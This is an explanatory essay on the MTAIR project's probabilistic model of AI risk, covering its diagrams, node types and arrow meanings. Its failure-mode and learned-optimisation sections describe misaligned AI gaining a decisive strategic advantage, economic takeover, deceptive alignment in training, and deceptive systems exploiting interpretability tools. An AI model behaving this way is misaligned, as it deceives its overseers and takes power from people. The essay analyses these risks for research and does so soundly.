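# The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project and its mix of argument and causal meanings

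## What was the MTAIR project, and how are its diagrams read?

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) set out to draw the debate about catastrophic risk from advanced AI as one large diagram and then attach probabilities to it. A team of sixteen, seven of them at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), built the diagram in Analytica, a commercial program for decision models. They published it as a series of forum posts in 2021 and as a summary report in 2022. "Transformative AI" loosely means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most of the model concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is nearer and somewhat better defined. HLMI means machines that can do, or quickly learn, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do. The team regarded HLMI as a precursor and likely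 cause of transformative AI.

The diagram's nodes represent different kinds of things. One stands for the cost of computing in a given year, another for a general claim about how intelligence works, and another for how far to trust a particular way of forecasting. Some arrows run from causes to effects and some from evidence to conclusions, but the diagram does not mark which are which. The project had no term for this mixture. The label "mixed semantics" comes from outside the project, as do names such as "world-state node" (for something in the world, such as the cost of computing) and "method node" (for the trust placed in a way of forecasting).

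### From a 2019 map to a 2022 report

The MTAIR project started from a map of contested hypotheses about AI alignment, which Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019). Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do reliably what its overseer intends, or at least to try. Shah was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which announced the map in *Rohin Shah Publishes "Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment"* (2019). Most boxes on the map hold a question under a short name. "ML scales to AGI?" is the question whether current machine-learning methods can reach general human-level ability without a basic change of approach. "Creeping failure?" is the question whether small problems could build up into a catastrophe as AI gradually gains influence. Arrows link the hypotheses to one another and to the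 scenarios and research approaches that they favour or disfavour. Cottier and Shah wanted to find cruxes, the questions on which a person's wider view of AI risk depends, so they left out premises that they thought nearly everyone in AI safety shared. They also warned that the arrows meant "flows of evidence or soft relations" and not strict logical implication.

Readers liked the map but found gaps in it. In the discussion under *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, someone asked why an arrow ran from agent-like AI to humans losing out economically. A co-author replied that some months had passed and nobody had written the reason down in detail, so the best they could offer was a reconstruction. Another possible arrow had seemed too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". In October 2021 a different reader listed arrows that seemed to be missing, said they had started rebuilding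 the map in belief-network software to put numbers on it, and asked whether the 2019 graph was still relevant to anyone's current work. It was still relevant to the MTAIR team, which included Cottier and had begun publishing its own enlarged version that July.

The project's first title was "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?". APL funded it for one year, while members from outside the laboratory volunteered. Daniel Eth of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of APL led the project. Shah gave feedback but was not on the team.

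APL declined to fund a second year, so the group turned to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement. According to the fund's *May 2021* (2021), a report on that round of grants, it gave $80,000 through Manheim. The application named seven people without full funding for the work. Split equally, the grant would have given each of them little more than $11,000, so for most of them MTAIR can only have been part-time work. Eth drew a salary from the Future of Humanity Institute, and Englander later had a grant from the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy. Eth was also a guest manager of the fund in that round and took no part in the decision. Oliver Habryka, the manager who wrote up the grant, supported it and thought the group promising, but found the plan "quite high-level and vague" and guessed that the main result would be more time for good researchers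 to think about AI risk.

The application promised a refined model with a written explanation, followed by structured interviews with experts and an interactive probabilistic version. The explanation came first, as eight posts on the AI Alignment Forum. David Manheim collected them in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), dated 28 July 2021, and described the model as preliminary. Different members wrote up the parts they had worked on. Issa Rice and Sammy Martin covered arguments from analogy, Eth covered the routes to HLMI, and Cottier covered the risks from learned optimisation and the effect of safety research. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), followed on 19 June 2022 and covers the same subjects in much the same order. Its abstract calls the software an "initial" implementation that can take in probability estimates.

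### A map first, numbers later

The team divided the work into two phases. In the first, they would map the hypotheses and disagreements, show which technical or governance proposals were relevant to each, and trace how all of this affected the likelihood of various catastrophes. In the second, they would turn the map into a quantitative model, using numbers from data and experts. The finished model could give a rough probability, for example, that transformative AI arrives by some date or that a given safety approach prevents a catastrophe. When the posts began to appear, the first phase was still under way and the second was mostly a plan. Six of the eight posts explain parts of the map, and only the last deals with obtaining numbers.

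The second phase was to use Monte Carlo simulation, which *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a later thesis on building such models by machine, defines as using random sampling to obtain numerical results. In an invented example, a user gives HLMI a 60% chance of arriving by 2060 and people a 20% chance of losing control of it if it does. In each run, the computer uses the first probability to draw at random whether HLMI arrives. If it does, the computer uses the second to draw whether people lose control. Roughly 1,200 of 10,000 runs will end in loss of control, which gives the user an estimate of about 12%.

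Multiplying 0.6 by 0.2 gives the same answer faster. Sampling becomes useful when the inputs are ranges of possible values, such as the cost of a computation in 2040 or the number of computations a brain performs, and fairly complex formulas connect them. With 10,000 runs, the typical sampling error in this example is about a third of a percentage point, but that figure doesn't include errors in the inputs. If the 20% was a guess and 5% would have been closer to the truth, the answer should have been closer to 3%, and more runs would not fix that. The results would therefore depend heavily on whose estimates users chose. The team meant to let them take a weighted average of expert opinion, select particular experts, or replace the estimates with their own.

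### Reading the Analytica diagrams

Analytica grew out of a series of experimental tools for policy analysis under uncertainty, including a 1980s program named Demos, according to *Analytica A Software Tool for Uncertainty Analysis and Model Communication*. The project chose it partly for practical reasons. When David Johnston (2021) asked about alternatives in *Who is working on structured crowd forecasting?*, Manheim answered that there were few good ones, that Analytica was already familiar, and that the company behind it was glad to support the project. Anyone with Windows could view a large model in the free version, but editing the full model required an expensive licence.

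The basic unit is the variable node, drawn as an oval or a rounded rectangle with a thin outline. In MTAIR it stands for a hypothesis, a crux or some other quantity of interest. A rounded rectangle with a thick outline is a module, a submodel containing its own nodes and arrows, and sometimes other modules. Small squares stand for the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. An AND square outputs "yes" only if all its inputs are "yes", an OR square outputs "yes" if at least one is, and a NOT square reverses its input. These squares cover only the simplest combinations. The software allows many other formulas, which are hard to draw, so a reader often cannot tell from the diagram how a node's inputs combine.

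An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first affects the probability given to the second, whether or not the first causes the second. Some nodes also have a small arrowhead at the edge with no visible connection. According to Analytica's *Glossary*, an arrowhead on the left of a node marks an input from outside the module, and one on the right marks an output to somewhere outside it. Clicking the arrowhead in the software lists the connected nodes, but readers of a printed diagram have to find them themselves.

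Italics mark an alias, which is a copy of a node that appears elsewhere. According to Analytica's *Alias nodes*, a variable can have only one original node but any number of aliases, which behave like the original in nearly every respect. MTAIR uses aliases freely because some hypotheses, such as those about the speed of AI progress, matter in several modules. A title that appears twice therefore refers to one variable, not two pieces of evidence.

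Aliases can also make Analytica draw a confusing double-headed arrow between two modules. This happens, for example, when a variable in module 1 influences a variable in module 2, and module 1 also contains an alias of a node from module 2. Analytica uses arrows between modules to show both facts, so the modules appear to influence each other. The model is a directed acyclic graph, which means that every arrow between nodes has one direction and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. A double-headed arrow therefore doesn't represent a feedback loop, such as one in which better AI speeds up hardware research and better hardware speeds up AI.

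Colours have no formal meaning, and each part of the model has its own scheme, but they help readers find their way around the top-level diagram, where most nodes are whole modules. Blue modules on the left hold the inputs: progress in hardware, AI and neuroscience, the race to build HLMI, and a module of analogies and general assumptions about intelligence. These feed the mostly orange modules in the middle, which cover the possible paths to HLMI, the speed and smoothness of the "takeoff" in capabilities around its arrival, and mesa-optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system with its own search process and objective. Green modules along the top represent safety research programmes. The modules towards the bottom right cover ways of preventing misaligned HLMI, either by aligning it in advance or by correcting course as problems appear, and then the conditions for failure.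 The two main outputs are red. "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI" covers cases in which a single HLMI or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could overcome any opposition in the world, and causes an existential catastrophe. "Loss of Control" covers slower failures, including those in which nobody ever gains such an advantage. The seventh post, *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, by Cottier, Eth and Martin, treats these failures as the outputs to watch when judging the effect of anything upstream.

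### Four kinds of diagram, with a barometer

MTAIR borrows from at least four traditions of diagramming, in which boxes and arrows can mean very different things. The example of a sailor with a barometer is enough to show the differences. Falling air pressure makes the barometer drop and also tends to bring storms.

In an argument map, the boxes are claims and the arrows are reasons for or against them. For example, "the barometer has dropped" supports "a storm is coming", and "this barometer sticks in cold weather" weakens that support. The map doesn't need probabilities. People use it to lay out who is relying on which claims, which is close to what Cottier and Shah were doing.

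A Bayesian network has variables for nodes, no loops, and a table of probabilities behind each node. The table gives the chance of each value of the node for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying the entries from the tables gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The arrows in a Bayesian network need not point from cause to effect. Suppose storms come on 20% of days, and a barometer reads low on 80% of stormy days and 10% of calm ones. Out of 100 days, 16 are stormy with a low reading and 8 are calm with a low reading, so the chance of a storm after a low reading is 16 in 24, or about 67%. When the reading is not low, the chance is about 5%. The arrow can run from storm to barometer, or from barometer to storm with a table that gives these two chances. Both networks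 give every combination of weather and reading the same probability.

In a causal model it must. An arrow from A to B there means that changing A would change B. The correct drawing has air pressure at the top, one arrow to the barometer, another to the storm, and none between those two. The difference shows up as soon as somebody acts. If the sailor sees the needle at "low", the chance of a storm is 67%. If the sailor opens the case and pushes the needle to "low" by hand, the chance remains 20%, because the push has cut the needle's connection with the air. The usual notation keeps the two apart:

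P(storm | low) = 0.67, but P(storm | do(low)) = 0.20

The first is the result of observing and the second of intervening. A Bayesian network without a causal reading supplies only the first.

An influence diagram adds choices and values. Analytica's *Classes of variables and other objects* defines a rectangle as a decision, which the decision-maker controls directly, an oval as a chance variable, and a hexagon as the objective, the quantity to maximize or minimize. For the sailor, the decision is whether to leave harbour. If a good day's fishing is worth 100 and being caught in a storm is worth −300, going out has an expected value of about −167 after a low reading and about +79 after a high one, so the sailor should go out only after a high reading. This calculation doesn't use the cause of the storm. Someone responding to the barometer needs only a reliable connection between reading and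 weather, whereas someone who hoped to prevent storms would have to know what causes them. MTAIR's own guide to its symbols mentions neither decision rectangles nor objective hexagons, although the team hoped that the model would help people choose between safety strategies.

In their exchange, Manheim resisted Johnston's assumption that the finished MTAIR model would amount to a Bayesian network. One reason was how many probabilities experts would have to supply. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no parents needs 32, and if all six variables have four levels each, it needs 3,072. The builders of a Bayesian network must also state firmly which variables are independent of which, given others, and a mistake there can mean redoing large parts of the network. Analytica lets a modeller connect nodes by ordinary algebra, use continuous quantities, and keep separate values for people with different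 viewpoints.

In return, the team gave up a standard feature of Bayesian-network software. Such software can take the network with the arrow from storm to barometer and work backwards from a low reading to the 67%. Manheim explained that Analytica can pass evidence from one node to another only if there is an explicit dependence in that direction. It computes each node from the nodes that feed it and redraws the arrows to match the formulas. For the reading to inform the forecast, the modeller therefore has to draw the arrow from the barometer to the storm.

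## Which nodes stand for states of the world, and which for claims about it?

Nearly all the variable nodes in MTAIR's diagrams look alike, whatever they stand for. A sailor could make the same kind of diagram about the weather. One oval might stand for whether a storm comes tomorrow, which is a state of the world. Another might stand for whether falling pressure generally brings storms, a claim that was true or false long before the sailor was born. The logbooks of a port across the bay could also have an oval, but only as evidence for that claim. If the barometer and the colour of the sunrise point to different weather, the sailor also needs an oval for how far to trust each of them, which isn't a fact about the weather.

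MTAIR's nodes fall into the same four kinds. A world-state node stands for an event, condition or quantity in the world. A general-hypothesis node stands for a general claim about intelligence or AI that is already true or false, even if nobody knows which. An evidence node stands for a finding or claim, often from another field, that supports or weakens a hypothesis. A method node stands for how much weight a way of reasoning or forecasting deserves.

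### Four tests

Four questions help to distinguish the kinds of node. Could anyone observe what the node stands for, now or later? Could anyone change it? Is it already true or false? Would two experts who disagree about it agree on what would settle their disagreement?

A reader who wants to act most needs to know whether anyone can change what a node stands for. If the model gives a 30% chance that governments will race to build HLMI, diplomats can try to lower that chance. If the 30% is instead the probability of a general claim about how intelligence works, research may move it towards 0% or 100%, but nobody can change whether the claim is true.

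| Node | Kind | Could anyone observe it? | Could anyone change it? | Already true or false? | Would experts agree on what settles it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per compute in a given year | World state | Yes | Yes | Not for future years | Largely |
| HLMI is distributed among many projects | World state | Yes, once HLMI exists | Yes | No | Partly |
| Lead project achieves decisive strategic advantage | World state | Perhaps only afterwards | Yes | No | Partly |
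| HLMI contains a mesa-optimizer | World state | Only by studying the system's workings | Yes | No | No |
| Hard paths hypothesis | General hypothesis | Indirectly | No | Yes | No |
| Marginal intelligence improvements are difficult at HLMI | General hypothesis | Indirectly | No | Yes, if there is one answer for every kind of HLMI | No |
| Strength of the instrumental convergence thesis in general | General hypothesis | Indirectly | No | Yes | Partly |
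| Evidence from neuroscience, such as a uniform neocortex | Evidence | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Citation patterns in machine learning | Evidence | Yes | Not for papers already published | Yes | Largely |
| Rapid acceleration of intelligence in hominin evolution | Evidence | Indirectly, from remains | No | Yes | Partly |
| Weighting of methods for forecasting timelines | Method | No | Yes, by editing the model | No | No |
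| Weighting of estimates of the computing HLMI needs | Method | No | Yes, by editing the model | No | No |

Several of these answers are debatable. The tests are also better at identifying world-state nodes than at separating hypotheses from evidence. For example, the claim that the neocortex has a uniform structure is a general one about brains, and it might be the main hypothesis in a neuroscientist's model. It counts as evidence in MTAIR because of what the team used it for.

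### The routes to failure

The clearest world-state nodes are in the hardware module, where the team calculated how much computing an HLMI project could afford each year by dividing its potential budget by the cost of computing. Anyone could check both figures once the year arrived. The failure modules also consist mostly of world-state nodes, but few of those are as easy to measure. These modules output what *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* calls "points of no return", states from which an existential catastrophe is very likely. They don't model the catastrophe itself because it could happen in too many ways.

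Three things must all be true for the node "Misaligned HLMI" to come out as "yes". HLMI has to arise, people have to be unable to correct its course as problems appear, and nobody can have found a way to align it beforehand. As a formula, with A, B and C for those three conditions:

P(misaligned HLMI) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

With invented values of 80%, 50% and 50%, the answer is 20%. The easily overlooked condition "given A and B" matters because course correction and advance alignment both depend partly on how well safety research goes. If course correction fails, advance alignment has probably failed too. If the last value is then 90% instead of 50%, the answer rises to 36%.

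People could correct course by fixing a misbehaving system, which should be possible if the HLMI is corrigible, meaning that it lets its overseers correct it. If it isn't, success depends on whether they notice the bad behaviour, which is harder if the system is deceptive or seeks influence, and on how much time they have before its abilities grow further. Alternatively, AI systems at or near the level of HLMI could make faster progress on safety than on capabilities. The team thought this more likely if early HLMI imitates or emulates humans, or if machines can work on the remaining safety problems. A separate module covers advance alignment, which includes research programmes that aim to get HLMI right on the first try.

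A misaligned HLMI still needs power to cause a catastrophe. The module on decisive strategic advantage first requires that "governing systems" fail to stop the leading project from gathering that power. These systems include states, laws, norms and rival HLMI projects. The module then considers three possibilities: several HLMIs form a coalition, the first HLMI gets far enough ahead before it has competitors, or one HLMI among many overtakes the rest.

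Cottier, Eth and Martin were very uncertain how large an advantage an HLMI would need. They pointed out that Hitler took over Germany mostly by manipulating its political system, without first owning most of its economy, and that Napoleon built his Grande Armée during his conquests rather than before them. A modest lead might be enough for an HLMI that could do something similar, but one that couldn't manipulate people well might need control of a large share of the world's resources.

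For this second case they built an "economic takeover" route, in which the project outgrows everyone else. They assumed that a project producing more than 50% of world GDP would in effect have taken over most of the world "without firing a shot". The calculation depends on the project's size when it reaches HLMI, its growth rate afterwards, and its lead over rivals. If a project produces 0.1% of world output and doubles its output every month while the rest of the world hardly grows, it needs about ten doublings, or ten months, to match everyone else combined. It would therefore succeed with a one-year lead but not with a six-month lead.

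Size, growth and lead are states of the world. The 50% line is a convention the modellers chose. They meant it as an upper limit on the advantage a project would need, so that the route gives a lower limit on the chance of takeover. That seems reasonable as a rough guide, although a project with 51% of world output would still face others who control 49% and might unite against it.

"Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI" requires that the leading project achieves this advantage and that the project is misaligned. To achieve the advantage, the project must be able to get it and must pursue it, either because the HLMI seeks influence or because the people in charge direct an obedient HLMI to pursue it. The project is misaligned if either the HLMI is misaligned or the people controlling it are sufficiently at odds with "humanity [or] morality" to cause the catastrophe themselves. Two observers could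 know everything about those people and still disagree about whether they meet this condition, because the observers disagree about morality.

The other main output, "Loss of Control", has three versions, all of which require that no project or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage. In "Slow-rolling Catastrophe", many HLMI systems pursue imperfect proxies for what people want and push civilisation irreversibly off course. This requires that HLMI is misaligned, that society has come to depend on AI, and that the proxies differ from people's real aims enough to threaten humanity's future. "Correlated Automation Failure" also requires misalignment and dependence, but here the systems seek influence and collectively take power from humans. In "Extreme Moloch", HLMI helps people pursue what they want, and competition between those people destroys most of what they value. This doesn't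 require technical misalignment. It doesn't require dependence on AI either, because people who could switch the systems off might still use them to compete.

Cottier, Eth and Martin admitted that the logic of this part was "more binary than we think is justified". They thought the outcomes should be less sharply separated and the steps from cause to effect less absolute. They had also left out recovery from a temporary loss of control, and worlds where only some HLMI systems are aligned.

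Binary logic makes it hard for the model to represent matters of degree. Suppose society depends moderately on AI, so that switching it off would close the ports but leave the farms working. A yes-or-no node can at best approximate this as a 50% chance of full dependence. People could then switch AI off freely in half the simulation runs and not at all in the other half. Neither kind of run describes the moderately dependent society, and the 50% represents a degree of dependence, whereas probabilities elsewhere in the model represent uncertainty.

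### Claims that are already true or false

Further upstream, the model relies on general claims, such as the hard paths hypothesis that environments which straightforwardly select for general intelligence are rare. If this is true, developers will find it harder to create the environment or training data that HLMI needs. They can search for better environments, but they can't change how common suitable ones are.

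Evolution produced human intelligence on Earth, but the team didn't treat this as enough to rule out a very improbable step between the first neurons and human intelligence. Even if most planets with animal-like life never get past such a step, anyone asking how likely it was lives on one of the few that did. The team also linked the hypothesis to whether intelligence needs a body, real or simulated, and noted an argument that learners may need a carefully ordered curriculum.

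Even the history of Earth is open to dispute. One reader suggested that earlier species might have matched human intelligence but lacked the hands to make tools, and so left no recognisable trace. In that case, evolution would have needed far less luck than the team supposed. A team member thought this very unlikely, partly because intelligence and dexterity each make the other more useful, and added that it would take ten or more such species to lower the estimated computing requirement by a factor of ten. If they had agreed about the past, they would still have needed to decide what counts as "rare".

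Two other nodes concern the difficulty of marginal intelligence improvements, which are small further gains in a system's intelligence. One is about whether these gains are hard to achieve around the level of HLMI, and the other is about whether they become exponentially harder, or worse, beyond it. If gains are hard around HLMI, HLMI is unlikely to arrive suddenly. If the difficulty then rises steeply, improvements in AI are unlikely to keep leading to further improvements for long.

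The team arrived at these nodes by working backwards from other people's arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, disagree about whether human evolution shows a huge gain in capability without a matching increase in selection for intelligence. They also disagree about how sudden the rise of powerful AI will be. The team supposed that an unstated belief about marginal improvements connected the two disagreements. This reconstruction is sensible, but the resulting node stands for something the debaters may never have stated in those terms. There may also be no single answer to how easy small improvements are, since they might be easy for a scaled-up language model and hard for an emulated human brain.

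Instrumental convergence is the idea that capable agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves. In the model, it bears on whether HLMI will seek influence. Cottier, Eth and Martin separated how strong the thesis is in general from how far HLMI meets its conditions, which is almost exactly the distinction between a claim and a state of the world. Engineers cannot change the general strength of the thesis, but they may well be able to choose whether to build HLMI that acts as an agent maximising some goal. Readers who reject the conclusion that HLMI will seek influence can now show whether they doubt the thesis or expect HLMI not to meet its conditions.

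"Intelligence Explosion" is harder to classify. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021) defines it as HLMI speeding up its own progress so much that the rate approaches vertical over a large range. That sounds like an event, and on their reading of the debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano expect it while the economist Robin Hanson does not. But in the model's software route, an explosion follows if HLMI is developed and three general claims hold: further improvements don't become steeply more difficult, there is no ceiling just above the human level, and progress depends mainly on available intelligence rather than slow physical processes. A second route, through hardware, works in much the same way.

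The type of HLMI that comes first makes no direct difference either, because Martin and Eth assumed that if any type could set off an explosion, somebody would eventually build it. So although the node describes an event, this part of the model includes no way to prevent that event once HLMI exists. A government couldn't use it to find out whether regulating research would halt an explosion. By the second test, then, the node behaves like a general hypothesis.

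### Findings and weights

Evidence nodes often come from subjects other than AI. If the human neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has the same basic structure throughout, a single simple algorithm may account for much of human intelligence, and other simple algorithms might perform as well when scaled up. The team cited experiments in which researchers rerouted ferrets' visual nerves to a part of the brain that handles hearing. It also cited blind people who learn to navigate by echoes, apparently using brain regions that normally serve vision. Both examples suggest that one region can take over another's work. However, the regions sit in the same places in different people, which suggests that they are specialised. Neuroscientists may well settle how uniform the neocortex is without learning anything about whether machines will improve quickly.

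The citation node comes from an argument by Hanson. If machine learning advanced in sudden leaps, a few breakthrough papers should collect an unusually large share of the field's citations. If citations are no more concentrated in machine learning than in other fields, that is some reason to think that improvements come slowly and with effort. Anyone with a citation database can check the concentration, but its implications for HLMI are far less certain. The team handled the finding and its implications separately in its calculations, so a user can be sure of the finding and still give it little influence.

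Some nodes mix a state of the world with a claim about it. One node in the brain section is about whether the small size of the human genome suggests that the brain's design is simple. The genome's size is a fact, while "suggests" marks an inference from it. A reader objected that the genome limits the brain's complexity only loosely, because much of the information can come from the environment. A team member replied that including the claim in the model marked it as a potential crux and wasn't necessarily an endorsement. That is a fair answer for a map of a debate, but once the node needs a probability, someone has to decide whether the number applies to the genome's size, the simplicity of the brain's design, or the inference from one to the other.

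The model uses method nodes where several ways of estimating the same thing give different answers. It can forecast HLMI from specific technical routes, from comparisons with past inventions, or from trends in automation, and it combines the results with weights. It also weights several estimates of how much computing HLMI would need, including one based on the computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood. A weight is a decision about how to reason, so no future observation will show that the correct weight for one of these estimates was 30%. The track records of forecasting methods can still make a weight more or less reasonable, and the team meant to use evidence from other technologies to judge the weights.

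### When one name has several meanings

One of the analogy nodes is called "ML exhibits easy marginal intelligence improvements". One reader asked whether "ML" (machine learning) meant the algorithms of the day, the algorithms people will use in high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or all ML algorithms. Each reading puts the node in a different one of the four kinds. If it means the algorithms of the day, the node is evidence that people can gather by testing existing systems. If it means the algorithms used in HLMI, the node is a state of the world that nobody can observe yet. If it means all ML algorithms, the node is a general hypothesis.

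The choice of reading can reverse the effect of someone's answer. The same reader leaned towards the view that one great insight, or a handful, would lead to HLMI and beyond, but that it had not yet happened. Someone with that view would say that current ML does not show easy improvements, but would still expect very rapid progress after the insight. On the first reading, answering "no" pushes the model towards slow progress, the opposite of what this person believes. A team member agreed that a big breakthrough was one way for improvements to be easy, and said another was that a small change, such as adjusting a setting in the training procedure, might produce a huge jump.

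The exchange also covered GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yudkowsky had cited its ability to write a working app from a short prompt, and the team took this as a sign that ML systems gain abilities quickly with more computing power. A team member spelled out the rest of the argument, including the condition that this fast scaling "applies to HLMI". The node's name covers both the observation about the ML of the day and the conclusion about HLMI.

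"Capability" causes a similar problem. One node in the takeoff part of the model is about whether an AI with somewhat less computing power than HLMI would be much less capable. In a comment below *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, the team conceded that the answer might depend on what "capable" means. In their deliberately cartoonish example, ten times more computing power takes a language model from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on a test. The error rate falls tenfold, so performance has grown in proportion to computing power and there is no jump. But the improved model might be able to plan over a year instead of a day and run a company, while the earlier one could do little more than write news articles, which would be an enormous jump in economic usefulness.

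According to the comment, the team would want the node to mean economic usefulness, but all the available evidence was about test scores, and direct evidence about usefulness might not appear until AI was much closer to HLMI. The team would then be using test scores to answer a question about usefulness, in the hope that the two are related.

Martin and Eth wanted a node for the number of fundamental breakthroughs remaining before HLMI, but they had not settled on what counts as one. The number matters because the last of a few breakthroughs should produce a larger jump than the last of a hundred. They based a provisional scale on the history of AI so far, in which they counted three major paradigms and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs. "Few" would mean up to two new paradigms and up to nine breakthroughs, and "intermediate" would mean three to nine paradigms and 10 to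 100 breakthroughs.

Martin and Eth then cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had listed four conceptual advances that were still necessary, including common-sense understanding and the ability to build on earlier learning. Russell's four fall under "few" if counted as breakthroughs and "intermediate" if counted as paradigms. Martin and Eth noticed that these advances looked more fundamental than their own examples and that each might correspond to a series of breakthroughs, which could raise the total further.

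### The learned-optimisation module

The module on mesa-optimisation has all of these problems. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term for cases in which a trained model is itself an optimizer. Training is a kind of optimisation, because an algorithm, the "base optimizer", adjusts a model until it scores well. The worry is that the trained model's own objective may resemble the one its developers intended without matching it.

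*Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* (Cottier, 2021) gives the example of an algorithm meant to find the shortest way out of any maze. In training, every door is red, including the exit. The algorithm may learn to search efficiently for the next red door. It then does well in training but goes wrong in a maze with a different exit, even though it searches as well as ever.

The module's output is "yes" if four conditions hold together:

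1. The HLMI contains a mesa-optimizer.
2. The mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned, which means that it behaves well in training but its objective doesn't hold up elsewhere.
3. The pseudo-alignment isn't safe enough to leave the HLMI corrigible.
4. People fail to stop the unsafe system from being deployed.

Each condition is a state of the world that developers could affect. Their inputs are more varied. One input to the first condition is whether people train the HLMI with a base optimizer, which depends on the type of HLMI. They would if they used deep learning, but not if they emulated a human brain.

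Another input is a node named "Argument for mesa-optimization". An argument can be good or bad, but it isn't an event or a measurable quantity. Cottier broke it down into three nodes of different kinds. The first is a general hypothesis that mesa-optimisers do better than collections of algorithms that are each highly tuned to one domain. The second is a choice developers make about whether the training task is generic, like predicting the next word in a large collection of text. The third combines features of the system's design and training that make a mesa-optimiser easier or harder to find.

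The remaining input for the first condition is a set of analogies. Firms arise within economies, and humans arose through natural selection, so both might be cases of one optimising process producing another. Existing AI systems are further examples, but people disagree about what they show. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, uses an explicit search through possible moves. If it plays well because of this search, that supports the claim that systems that search will generalise better. It was unclear how much AlphaZero gained from the search compared with simply having a larger network.

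The second condition takes up little of the diagram because Cottier had seen little debate about it. There are many more ways to do well in training by accident than to have exactly the right objective. The third condition is more complicated. It depends partly on Christiano's general hypothesis that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible over time, and partly on how harmful the objectives of mesa-optimisers tend to be, since they might be odd but harmless.

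Its other input is deceptive alignment, which Cottier explained using employees on a trial period. One works hard because they value hard work for its own sake. Another wants to do whatever the company wants, and tries to find out what that is. A third wants only a salary, so they work hard until the job is secure and then do the minimum. A deceptive mesa-optimiser resembles the third employee, because it performs well in training for the sake of what it can do later. One argument that deception is likely is that almost any objective gives a system a reason to behave well until training ends, whereas sincerely following the developers' wishes requires a very specific one. This too is a claim about the space of possible systems, and the conclusion depends on how one counts them.

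The fourth condition concerns preventing deployment, which requires people to know that the system is unsafe and to coordinate to stop it. Deception makes it harder for them to know that the system is unsafe. Research on looking inside AI systems could help, but the module includes the possibility that it makes matters worse, because a deceptive system might exploit weaknesses in the tools.

All four conditions depend on the definition of a mesa-optimiser, which is disputed. Evan Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimisation is "notoriously difficult to define" and that people had proposed many definitions. Under the 2019 paper's definition, a system is an optimiser if it internally searches through possible plans or actions according to some objective. Hubinger mentioned an alternative based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which a system counts as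 an optimiser if treating it as having beliefs and goals helps to predict its behaviour, whatever is going on inside. A system could easily meet one definition and not the other. Even using the paper's definition, Cottier was uncertain whether GPT-3, which already existed, was a mesa-optimiser. Engineers had designed its architecture and training procedure, but training produced the algorithm it runs, so the design alone doesn't show whether that algorithm performs a search.

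The module follows the account of Hubinger and colleagues closely. Cottier considered responses and rival perspectives but did not model them explicitly. A user who thinks "mesa-optimiser" is the wrong concept can only enter a low probability for the first condition, just as a user who accepts the concept but thinks such systems unlikely would. The definition matters even more in the analogies part, which starts from the probability someone would give knowing only the definition of a mesa-optimiser and none of the arguments or examples.

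A difference in definition can also distort the results when users combine answers from several experts. Suppose one expert defines "mesa-optimiser" broadly and gives a 90% chance that HLMI contains one and a 20% chance that such a system is dangerous. Another defines it narrowly and gives 30% and 60%. Both sets of answers imply an 18% chance of a dangerous mesa-optimiser, and the two experts may expect exactly the same future. But if a user averages their answers node by node, the chances become 60% and 40%, and the result is 24% instead of 18%.

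## What does an arrow mean if it is not a cause?

The team drew MTAIR's arrows to show what informs what, and told readers that the result was "not a causal model per se". Some arrows run from causes to effects, but the team included a causal link only where it helped with an estimate.

An arrow from A to B is causal if changing A would change B, and evidential if learning about A changes the probability assigned to B. Many arrows are both, since a cause is usually evidence for its effect. Arrows that are only evidential are the troublesome ones, because they look the same as the rest. Arrows between whole modules are even harder to interpret, because each one stands for all the links between the nodes inside, and those links may be of both kinds.

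### Causes, definitions and clues

Most arrows in the hardware module are causal. If the cost of computing halves, the same budget buys twice as much computing. Other factors affect the budget in turn. The team started it at the price of the most expensive AI project of 2021 and let it grow, at first with the recent trend in AI spending and later with world GDP. If companies race to HLMI, the budget rises to a level typical of technology firms' research budgets. If a government launches a large project, the budget rises to about 1% of the richest country's GDP, roughly the share spent on the Apollo and Manhattan programmes. Launching such a project would therefore change the budget, then the computing available, and probably the date of HLMI.

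One team member imagined a forecaster who would expect HLMI by 2035 if Moore's law continued, but who predicted 2050 because they expected Moore's law to end before 2030. The "if" in that forecast is causal, because keeping Moore's law going would make HLMI arrive sooner.

Other arrows express definitions. "Misaligned HLMI" consists of its three conditions and is not a further event that follows them. Someone who plans to act can safely rely on these arrows, because changing one of the conditions automatically changes the result.

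The clearest purely evidential arrow is in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*. It runs from the HLMI timeline to the number of breakthroughs that researchers still need to make. A short timeline implies that very few remain, and a longer one may imply more. In the same way, a hiker's early arrival suggests that the path was short, although it did nothing to shorten the path. Martin and Eth told readers that "it's fine if this logic feels 'backwards'" and reminded them of the rule about arrows.

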